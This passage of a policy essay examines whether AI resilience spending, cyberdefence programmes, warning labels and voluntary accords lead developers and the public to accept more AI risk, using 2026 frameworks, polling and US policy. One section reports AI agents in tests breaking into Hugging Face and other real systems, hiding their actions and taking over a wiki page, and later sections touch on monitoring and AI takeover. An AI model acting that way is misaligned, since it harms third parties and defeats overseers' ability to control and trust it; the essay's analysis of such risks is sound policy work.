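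Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both of which involve models able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay as needed to match their precautions.

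Neither commitment depends on society's defences. Anthropic (2026) clarified in a note on an April update that it remains free to pause for other reasons. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision.

Resilience could still affect how Anthropic classifies a model. One of its thresholds concerns novel chemical and biological weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. If a country could produce vaccines very quickly, fewer weapons might be able to cause that much harm, and a model that would otherwise have met the threshold might fall below it. Anthropic also plans to recommend policies for detecting and responding to such weapons early, so it may help build defences that have this effect.

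All three companies can therefore change their precautions in response to rivals' conduct, but only Google explicitly treats expected outside defences as a reason for less security. This supports the view that rivalry matters more, but the support is limited because a framework records what a company is willing to do, and a company may not give all its reasons in public.

### OpenAI's billion-dollar cyberdefence commitment

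A developer can give a new model, or security tools based on it, to the people who maintain important software before releasing the model publicly. The maintainers can then find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

OpenAI runs a cyberdefence programme called Daybreak. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded an OpenAI post dated 10 August and titled "Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows". The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. The offer was initially for American organisations such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within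 weeks.

OpenAI unveiled its most capable model yet, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day, so it did not wait for the new commitment to improve anyone's defences. Some organisations may have had help from Daybreak earlier, but a water company that joined on 3 September got none before the unveiling.

OpenAI justified the urgency by warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months "as models around the world become increasingly capable". Days earlier it had joined more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, in warning that time was running short to strengthen cyberdefences. If other companies' models will soon enable attacks anyway, a developer improves safety less by delaying its own. The same prediction can therefore support both more spending on defence and an early release.

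The commitment also makes commercial sense. It is largely access to OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company much less than $1 billion to provide and could turn utilities and banks into paying customers. A company interested mainly in revenue might therefore make the same offer as a cautious one, although the tools would be just as useful to a water company either way.

### Why a head start can mean caution or risk compensation

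Suppose a company gives defenders access to a model in March and releases it to everyone in June. If it would otherwise have released the model in March, the head start delayed the release by three months, which is caution. If it would otherwise have waited until December for companies to patch their systems, the head start brought the release forward by six months, which is risk compensation. Outsiders cannot tell from the dates which of these happened, because the dates are the same in both cases.

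In the second case, suppose a December release would have caused expected losses of $50 million without the programme and $30 million with it. If the June release causes expected losses of $60 million, the offset is 1.5. Every defender who took part is better off than if they had faced the same June release without the programme, but society is worse off than if the programme had never existed.

Head starts also leave some defenders out. An attacker may be able to use a released model against a water utility in any country, including one whose utilities have had no access to the defensive tools. Even a utility with access must install patches, and a small one may have nobody to do so. If the developer bases its release date on when the best-prepared defenders finish, it may release the model while others are still exposed.

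### The breach of Hugging Face and the August slowdown

During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI software, and tried to hide its actions, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reports. In early September, it emerged that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it, according to Fortune (2026).

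OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons: the breach and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that rapid progress in its own research had added to the urgency.

The slowdown mostly affected training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios reported that much of OpenAI's research on Astra and cybersecurity remained paused until the company could meet a tougher security standard.

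OpenAI's remedies were also internal. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* lists closer monitoring of models' reasoning and internal activity, alignment training at more stages, and tighter security where OpenAI trains and tests models. Restarting the paused research depended on the security of the work itself, rather than on how well other companies could withstand an attack.

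Neither hypothesis predicts this very well. If rivalry and revenue were all that mattered, OpenAI would have been less likely to pause voluntarily, although it may have expected that another breach would drive away customers or bring regulation. OpenAI slowed down because it was worried about controlling its own systems, not because it was waiting for society's defences to improve.

Outside defences were somewhat relevant because the breach harmed another company. If Hugging Face had kept the agent out, OpenAI might have had less reason to pause. So if models can cause damage during tests, defences can affect training as well as releases, although nobody has shown that they affected training in this case.

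OpenAI's slowdown weakens the objection that developers have no restraint to relax. But fixing security flaws in the power grid would do little to replace this kind of restraint, because it would not help OpenAI monitor a model in training or stop the model from evading its controls.

The slowdown was also limited. eWeek notes that it was not a freeze on development, and OpenAI unveiled Astra 16 days after announcing the slowdown. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to company figures quoted by Fortune. A company can also pause one kind of training and still prepare to develop AI faster later. In a newsletter about pacing its model development, OpenAI reported that it had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

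### Calls to pace the frontier

Some developers' leaders have linked the speed of AI development more directly to society's readiness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that nobody was ready for what would follow if AI kept improving so quickly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common among developers until shared safety standards existed. He had also signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development.

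In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported him. In an open letter, more than 1,300 computer scientists called on Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

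If developers should slow down because society is unprepared, they have less reason to slow down once it is prepared. This is the best evidence that resilience might lead developers to move faster, though not necessarily more dangerously. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if better institutions make the safety threshold rise at a speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5, firms that keep to the threshold develop AI 60 per cent faster and the danger stays at zero.

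Real developers cannot observe such a threshold. They would have to estimate how prepared society was, and a company that wanted to release a model would be tempted to overestimate it. Pacing would then allow risk to grow even though every company claimed to follow the rule.

The public statements are also weak evidence about what the companies will do. Amodei may have used "institutions" to mean regulators more than hospitals or power companies. Pachocki tied voluntary slowdowns to shared safety standards among developers, which could exist even if society's defences were poor. And until its rivals agree to a collective slowdown, a company gives up little by supporting one.

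### What a better test would need

Researchers cannot observe how fast the same developers, building the same models, would have moved in 2026 if society's defences had been better or worse. Comparing developers with each other does not solve this problem, because they face much the same defences. A power grid that is secure against one company's models, for example, is generally secure against another's. Developers also differ in money, customers and attitudes to risk, any of which could explain why one moves faster than another.

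Coincidences in timing could mislead in either direction. OpenAI slowed some of its training ten months after the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge. The reasons OpenAI gave had nothing to do with the pledge, but the timing could lead someone to conclude that resilience spending makes developers more careful.

Developers have also had little new protection to respond to. By early December 2026 the Foundation had paid out only a small part of its pledge, and much of what the money funds will take time to build. Even if developers have not responded so far, they might once the defences work. They can also respond earlier, to defences they expect, as Google's reasoning about cyberdefence shows.

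A more informative test would compare safeguards against different dangers in the same developer's models. Suppose cyberdefences improve greatly over two years but biological defences do not. Over the same period, the models' refusal rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent for risky cybersecurity requests and from 95 to 90 per cent for risky biology requests. Competition might have loosened both sets of safeguards, but the extra 15-point fall for cybersecurity would be consistent with the developer responding to better cyberdefences.

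Even then, researchers would need to account for two other possible explanations before attributing the difference to better defences. Businesses may pay more for help with cybersecurity than for help with biology, and rivals might have released unguarded models that were good at hacking but poor at biology.

Release dates would be easier to interpret if developers recorded their plans in advance. Before giving defenders a head start, a company could tell an independent evaluator when it would release the model without one. It could also name the defences it was waiting for, such as a patch installed at nine in ten of the utilities on a list. If the company then released the model before that date, or before those defences were in place, the evaluator would have evidence of risk compensation.

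## Visible protection and false public reassurance

Most voters, unlike an independent evaluator, cannot check whether utilities have installed their patches, so they judge their protection by what they see and hear. If a visible measure does not work, they may accept faster AI development because they wrongly believe the measure protects them.

Suppose the government announces the patching programme from the earlier example, but nobody installs the patches. If people believe the announcement and risky development still increases by a third, yearly losses rise from 100 to 133. This is the worst case of risk compensation, because society gets all the extra risk and no protection. The offset is undefined here, because calculating it would require dividing by a protective effect of zero.

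A measure that works a little can also do harm if people think it works well. If the patches alone would have cut losses from 100 to 90, but risky development again grows by a third, losses rise to 120. The offset is 3 because the riskier development adds 30 to losses, three times the 10 that the patches alone would have removed.

A developer that overestimates outside safety work takes too much risk for the same reason, as in the formal model of a single developer. But false reassurance can increase the danger even when the developer knows how well the measure works, if voters and legislators overestimate it and stop pressing for limits.

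### Security theatre

The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" in 2003, according to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007). Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes him using it for measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". His example is a guard who checks photo IDs in an office lobby, which looks like security even though a dangerous visitor can also have an ID.

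Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, qualified his criticism of security theater. He had visited a maternity ward where each baby wore an electronic bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. An American baby had about a 1 in 375,000 chance of being abducted, compared with a 1 in 145 chance of dying in infancy, so the bracelets could prevent very little harm. Schneier thought they were mainly meant to reassure mothers, and he approved. When people feel less safe than they are, an inexpensive measure that calms them makes their sense of risk more accurate.

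He took the same view of the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks. They could do little against a terrorist, but they may have persuaded frightened people to fly again, and flying was safe.

This defence works only if the public's fear exceeds the danger. Schneier could check that for baby abductions because the United States counts abductions and infant deaths. There is no comparable count for the worst AI disasters, so nobody can show that the public fears them too much.

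Even justified reassurance can become outdated. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* reports an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks that if the danger grows later, people will still feel reassured and underestimate it. This is a serious problem for AI, because a warning banner can stay the same for years while the models behind it become far more capable.

### What undercover tests found at airports

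In 2015, agents posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. In one test, an agent set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that officials confirmed the total to CNN.

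Airport screening failed 96 per cent of the 70 tests. If the tests had been a random sample, the true failure rate would probably lie between 88 and 99 per cent. But the agents were trying to beat the system, so an ordinary criminal might have been caught more often. The tests also could not measure how many people left their weapons at home because they expected a search. Screening may therefore have prevented some attacks even though it detected very few weapons in the tests.

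Outsiders cannot easily assess the tests in more detail. ABC News wrote that they took place at dozens of airports, but John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), testified to a Senate committee that they took place at eight airports. Officials would not give the dates. Roth's office, DHS OIG, had done eight such audits since 2004, but could discuss the results publicly only in general terms because they contained classified or sensitive information.

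Once the figure was out, the government quickly moved the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, to another job (Schneier, 2015, *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*). Roth told senators that the department's head had, within 24 hours of seeing the first results, ordered a plan to correct the failures. But Roth's office had also found significant weaknesses in 2011, in broader tests of an earlier generation of scanners.

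Some of the later repairs may not have happened. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Congress's auditors found that the TSA's leaders did not check whether local officials were fixing the weaknesses that covert tests had revealed. The Council's view is that a test an organisation ignores can be far worse than no test. A testing programme can reassure people even if nobody acts on the results.

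### Fantasy documents and school drills

Written plans can reassure people much as guards do. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) studied plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war, evacuate huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and clean up enormous oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents". According to his publisher's summary, such plans "have no chance to succeed" but serve as symbols of control. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, explains that organisations write them to persuade others that they can handle emergencies threatening thousands or even millions of lives.

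The National Guard's commanders presumably knew that their troops' guns were empty, but the managers and experts in Clarke's book often believed their own plans. A fantasy document can therefore mislead the public and also the people in charge, who are then more likely to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

Reports written after a disaster can have the same fault. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many "lessons learned" reports are written to show that somebody in authority has done something, and have little to do with what caused the disaster. Few people notice, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation has learned anything until the next disaster.

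A plan for recovering from an AI takeover would be a fantasy document almost by definition, since a takeover is irreversible. A plan for restoring a hospital's computers after a cyberattack need not be one, because the hospital can test the plan by switching the computers off one weekend and timing how long the staff take to get them running again.

In the "duck and cover" drills of the 1950s, American schoolchildren practised sheltering under their desks from a nuclear explosion. A desk could protect a child several miles from the blast against flying glass and falling plaster, but it could not save a child close to the blast and gave little protection from fallout. The drills misled parents to the extent that they suggested schools were ready for nuclear war.

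### How to recognise real hardening

Four features make it more likely that a measure does what people believe it does:

- Someone who wants to defeat the measure has tried to.
- The organisation responsible publishes the failures and says whether it has fixed them.
- Those who claim credit for the measure also pay for it.
- A public statement lists the dangers the measure does not cover.

Each of these four signs has limits. Publishing every weakness at an airport would help attackers, so an agency might publish only the number of failures and the share it has repaired. Cost is a weak sign because security theatre can also be expensive, and taxpayers often pay for a measure while politicians take the credit. A measure with none of the four signs may still work, but the public has little reason to rely on it.

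In a fairly demanding test, warning labels changed how people perceived a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them, but not how much it influenced them. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some participants saw no label, and some saw only a statement that the chatbot was AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these warnings included a sentence about the harm this can do.

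Telling people the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, because the margins of error include a reduction of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn of "a false sense of protection". The warnings shown to users lowered their trust, so they were not falsely reassured. Legislators who require a label are more likely to be misled into thinking they have dealt with the problem.

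Other labels raise confidence directly. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that people expected to do better at a simple movement task when told that AI was assisting them, but they did no better. This mistake was harmless in the task but could matter more in a hospital.

Voluntary audits vary more than labels do. An audit can have all four features if the auditor is allowed to attack the model, publish its findings and say what it did not examine, but it may have none if the company decides what is tested and keeps the results private. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) uses the term "governance and ethical AI washing" for cases where companies announce principles without enforceable measures or clear accountability.

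However, a certificate from a weak audit may not reassure many people. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study that found labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence that they did. One suggested explanation is that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and make little difference to people who already trust a system or firmly distrust it.

Company-funded resilience grants, which are similar to the OpenAI Foundation's programme, are easier to assess individually than as a total. A grant to secure a water utility can pay for professional testers to try to break in before and after the work. If they succeed in 18 of 20 attempts before it and 5 of 20 afterwards, the utility has good evidence of improvement and a list of what still needs fixing. The size of a pledge doesn't show whether security has improved. Those running a programme that covers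 cyberattacks and epidemics should also state that it offers little protection from AI takeover.

### What the public thinks of AI safeguards

Americans do not currently seem reassured. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 56 per cent of 1,007 likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 18 per cent were more excited than concerned. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, so they may not represent all voters.

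Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports similar distrust among 1,690 adults surveyed the same month. Forty-three per cent thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought the rules mainly protected the public. Nine in ten wanted companies to disclose their safety tests. However, when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation.

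Polling from 2025 is consistent with this. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) asked American voters in June, September and November of that year about overriding states' AI laws, and found strong opposition in both parties. The institute has campaigned against overriding those laws, so its results deserve some caution, but the AI Policy Institute later found that only 16 per cent of voters would bar states from regulating AI.

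Opinion elsewhere is less uniform. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that people in all seven preferred safety to innovation. On average they also preferred government to private authority, but Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

These surveys mostly cover opinions about who should be in charge of safety. They provide much less evidence about whether people believe existing safeguards work, the belief that false reassurance would change.

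The AI Policy Institute found that 57 per cent of voters would ban local data centres if the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent would do so if the alternative was a centre whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements. This difference does not show that the requirements reassured voters. A voter who prefers a regulated centre to a ban, and a ban to an unregulated centre, would support the ban in the first case and oppose it in the second. The safeguards in the question were also compulsory, whereas most of the worry about safety theatre concerns voluntary ones.

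### Whether announcements reduce demand for regulation

The best evidence that visible protection can weaken demand for regulation comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less likely to seek much stricter government rules when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A joint promise by all the frontier AI developers might therefore weaken demand for regulation more than a promise by one.

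In two studies of corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that announcements that companies were changing their practices sometimes increased, rather than reduced, support for laws requiring the change. The effect depended on people's politics. The announcements may have increased support by drawing attention to a problem that people had not thought needed a law.

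Both teams studied companies that restrained themselves. A vaccine stockpile doesn't restrain companies, so voters might see it as a substitute for regulation, as unrelated to regulation, or as a sign that regulation is overdue.

No known experiment tests whether announcing AI safety or resilience measures lowers demand for AI regulation. The closest one, in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), was about safeguards to protect an AI system from suffering. AI researchers and members of the American public imagined working at a company whose most advanced model had feelings, and said whether they supported the project. Telling them there were no safeguards lowered support by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, while telling them there were safeguards made no significant difference compared with saying nothing.

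People may have assumed that a company would have safeguards unless they heard otherwise. If voters also assume that public safety protections exist, announcing a programme would do little to reassure them, while admitting that one had failed could greatly alarm them. Officials would then have a reason to hide failures. But the experiment measured support for a project, not for regulation, and people may care less about a machine's suffering than about their own safety.

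Three survey studies give only indirect clues, because none shows what would happen if an announcement changed people's minds. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that people who trust AI more may support government intervention less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but found more support among people who saw AI as a high risk. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that one of the best predictors of whether people wanted legal requirements was whether they thought current EU rules were adequate.

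If 78 per cent of American voters want mandatory standards, a reassuring announcement would have to change the minds of more than a third of them to bring support below half. A smaller effect could still matter if it reached the few activists and officials who keep attention on the issue, and Malhotra and colleagues found that both groups respond.

Companies have an incentive to try to reassure the public. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which advocates AI regulation, argues that technology executives can no longer oppose every rule because of public fear, so they propose their own to stay "in the driver's seat". The Verasight results suggest that many people already suspect this.

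### When visible preparation causes alarm

Hearing about a new resilience programme may frighten people who had never thought about the danger, because they learn that experts take it seriously. It may also calm people who were already worried, because they learn that somebody is working on it. Kennedy's call for fallout shelters seems to have frightened people more than it calmed them.

There is weak evidence that discussion of AI risk can cause alarm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard before and after the event. The audience's median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to an existential catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and the talk was about the danger,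 not preparations for it.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people used AI chatbots. Participants came to see the chatbots' answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. In a follow-up survey, some participants described the warnings as a reminder or a check, while others described them as reassurance or a safety net.

An experiment could separate alarm from reassurance by telling one group nothing, a second about an AI danger, and a third about the same danger and a programme to reduce it. Suppose 60 per cent of the first group, 70 per cent of the second and 64 per cent of the third support a binding rule. Announcing the programme would then raise support by 4 points among people who hadn't heard of the danger, because the announcement also tells them about it, and lower support by 6 points among people who already knew.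 As more people learn about AI risks, the same announcement could start to reduce demand for regulation instead of increasing it.

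## Resilience as an argument against restricting developers

Voters may treat a resilience programme as a substitute for regulation without thinking much about it, but some writers openly recommend the substitution. If governments follow their advice, society will have better defences and fewer limits on AI developers. This would be risk compensation only if the defences persuaded people to accept fewer limits.

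### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restricting access

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe AI as a "normal technology" whose economic effects will arrive gradually. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's dangers justify restricting what companies can release. They would rather make society more resilient to people who misuse AI.

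Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that restrictions are brittle. Nuclear non-proliferation has required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and they say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could make the restrictions ineffective all at once, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

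They also expect restrictions to concentrate power in the government. To stop a dangerous capability from spreading, the government would have to control open-weight models and paid access to closed ones, probably through licences. It would need more control as AI advanced, and could demand similar powers over the next technology that criminals might misuse. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

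Resilience measures work regardless of who built the model. Anyone can download a fuzzer, a program that finds software flaws at a scale no human can match, yet fuzzers became a core tool for defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so screening DNA orders helps whether or not AI supplied the instructions.

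This is a stronger case against permanent restrictions than against temporary ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. Suppose criminals using a new model would cost hospitals $100 million a month until the hospitals finished patching their systems, which would take a year. Keeping the model from criminals for the first four months would cut the losses from $1.2 billion to $800 million. Patching twice as fast instead would cut them to $600 million, and doing both would cut them to $200 million. If the hospitals never patched, the restriction would only postpone the losses.

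Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But developers already bear only some of the harm they risk causing, and they have even less reason to take care if taxpayers pay for the defences and governments drop the restrictions.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think a restriction needs more justification when a less restrictive alternative exists, such as investing in resilience. Yet they admit that the US government has invested little in resilience, partly because state capacity is weak. A government that accepted their argument but failed to build the defences would have neither restrictions nor defences. They predict that policymakers who neglect resilience will be forced to adopt harsher measures. If they are right, better defences lead to fewer restrictions by preventing the emergencies that would prompt them.

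### Resilience as an advantage in the AI race

Governments might spend more on resilience if they thought it would help them beat their rivals. Jackson (2026) argues that it could help in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. The five races in the "pentathlon" are to develop the most advanced AI, adopt it across the economy, dominate the global market, gain military power from it, and avoid a large-scale disaster.

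Jackson thinks too many strategies treat the contest as a sprint to advanced AI. He sees reaching it first as only the start of a marathon, in which the benefits arrive year by year and the winner is whoever keeps the most after subtracting the damage from accidents. He expects accidents to be routine, because companies are adding unpredictable AI agents to systems already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure.

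He illustrates this with a runner-up country that gets advanced AI later but loses 5 per cent less to AI damage. The table adds invented numbers to his example. Both countries gain 100 a year from AI before damage, and the runner-up starts two years late.

| Winner's yearly damage | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 362 years |
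| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 6.4 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead when it starts |

A small advantage in resilience therefore decides the race only if damage cancels out nearly all the benefit. Jackson agrees that resilience matters less in the more favourable scenarios.

The argument could discourage or encourage racing. A country that expects to overtake its rival later has less reason to cut corners now, but a country with good defences can race and expect the resulting accidents to do less harm.

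Jackson does not use resilience to argue for lighter rules. He says either regulation or markets could bring it about, and some of his proposals would limit what companies do with AI, for example by capping how many orders an agent can place in an hour. He also recommends adding switches to shut down misbehaving agents and keeping manual systems that can take over if AI fails. Unlike the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, these measures would impose costs on companies that use AI.

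Companies may not pay those costs voluntarily. After the September 2001 attacks, researchers worried that firms would not protect themselves if a less careful firm on the same network could still bring them down. Jackson expects a similar problem with AI and suggests that firms could work together or governments could take the lead.

### Altman's society-wide response

OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for resilience in March 2026, when he announced the OpenAI Foundation's spending plans for the next year. He wrote that no company alone could sufficiently reduce threats such as new biological weapons, and that "we will need a society-wide response" (TechRadar's *'AI will also present new threats to society'*). He called this a "resilience-style approach", according to The News International's *Sam Altman announces $1 billion plan to tackle global challenges*.

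Altman explained the reasoning in April, in a discussion reported in *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate* (Lagonsin, 2026). What he called "classical AI safety thinking" assumed that people could align a small number of systems and manage them in isolation. But if many developers build advanced AI, one developer's safeguards don't prevent misuse of the others' models. Even if OpenAI refused every request for help with a pathogen, society would still need to detect an outbreak caused with a different model. Zaremba describes the same change of mind, saying that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on alignment, which he now considers only one part of the problem.

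The argument is convincing as a case for better defences, and Altman did not present it as a case against limits. Speakers in the April discussion said developers would still need to test and restrict their models. OpenAI also slowed some of its own training four months later.

The resilience argument could lead the public to see an AI-assisted epidemic as mainly a problem for health agencies, and to demand less of the developers whose models made the attack easier. That would benefit OpenAI, but there is no good evidence that Altman's statements have had this effect.

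### Failures that society cannot correct

All three arguments work best for failures that society can survive and learn from. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites and search engines, before better software and faster patching improved security. Zaremba gives the example of fire, which burned down whole cities and led societies to develop hydrants, fire departments and building codes over time.

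Nobody could learn from human extinction or undo an AI takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about misuse, so it does not cover misaligned systems that act on their own. Jackson mentions extinction but leaves it out of his scenarios, the worst of which stops just short of global catastrophe. He acknowledges that competitive advantage might seem the wrong way to think about risk if humanity's survival is at stake.

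Even a small chance of extinction would greatly change the marathon he describes. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of extinction within 50 years would be 39 per cent. If extinction happened, a country that had cut the cost of ordinary accidents by 5 per cent would die out along with its rival.

Speed is also a problem for recoverable failures. Zaremba notes that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades for electricity, but will have only years for AI. If serious accidents happen faster than people can fix their causes, society may not learn enough from one to prevent the next.

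The objection does not show that restricting access would work. If such restrictions last only a few months, they cannot prevent a takeover for long either. The objection better supports limiting how fast the leading developers train new models. If those developers slowed down, the publicly available models behind theirs would take longer to become dangerous, unless other developers overtook the leaders.

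### How the US government justifies light rules

The Trump administration has supported both defensive measures and light regulation of AI, but has mostly given reasons other than resilience for the light regulation. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure and better federal preparation for AI incidents. It also promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", and described AI as a race for global dominance, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

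The defensive measures were in the plan's section on infrastructure. Deregulation was one of the main themes of the innovation section, the longest of the three, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* praised the administration for treating cybersecurity and innovation as complementary. That is a reason to pursue both, but it does not mean the defences justify less regulation.

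In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to start strengthening cyberdefences within 30 days. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), included help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

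The order specified that these provisions gave no authority for mandatory licensing. Trump justified his approach by saying that America led in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He did not claim that the new defences, which agencies had not yet built, had made licensing unnecessary.

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order still introduced some oversight, apparently in response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models (law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). This is consistent with risk compensation, since people who take more risk when they feel safer should also take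 less when they feel threatened.

The White House Accord of September 2026 was a clearer attempt to offer safety measures in place of regulation. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four kinds of oversight:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems.
- A company team to check that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
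- A board committee to oversee the work and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of this makes a power grid or hospital harder to attack, so the Accord does not count as hardening. It also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as AI develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

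If the Accord reduces pressure for binding rules, it will do so because developers have promised to restrain themselves. Malhotra and colleagues found this effect when companies in other industries adopted voluntary programmes. The Accord could have this effect even if, as Gan expects, it does not slow AI development.

In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). At its first meeting, the task force agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, and to develop a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules, and that Trump thinks more regulation would hold America back in its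 competition with China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason, calling AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist (The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*). Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may oppose regulation even if society's defences are weak.

The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. Its duties include preventing the misuse of AI and advising on proposals that support innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Kapoor and Narayanan recommend putting the burden on people who misuse AI instead of on developers. Prosecution does that, but it can't be used against a misaligned AI system.

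### Telling risk compensation from a prior preference

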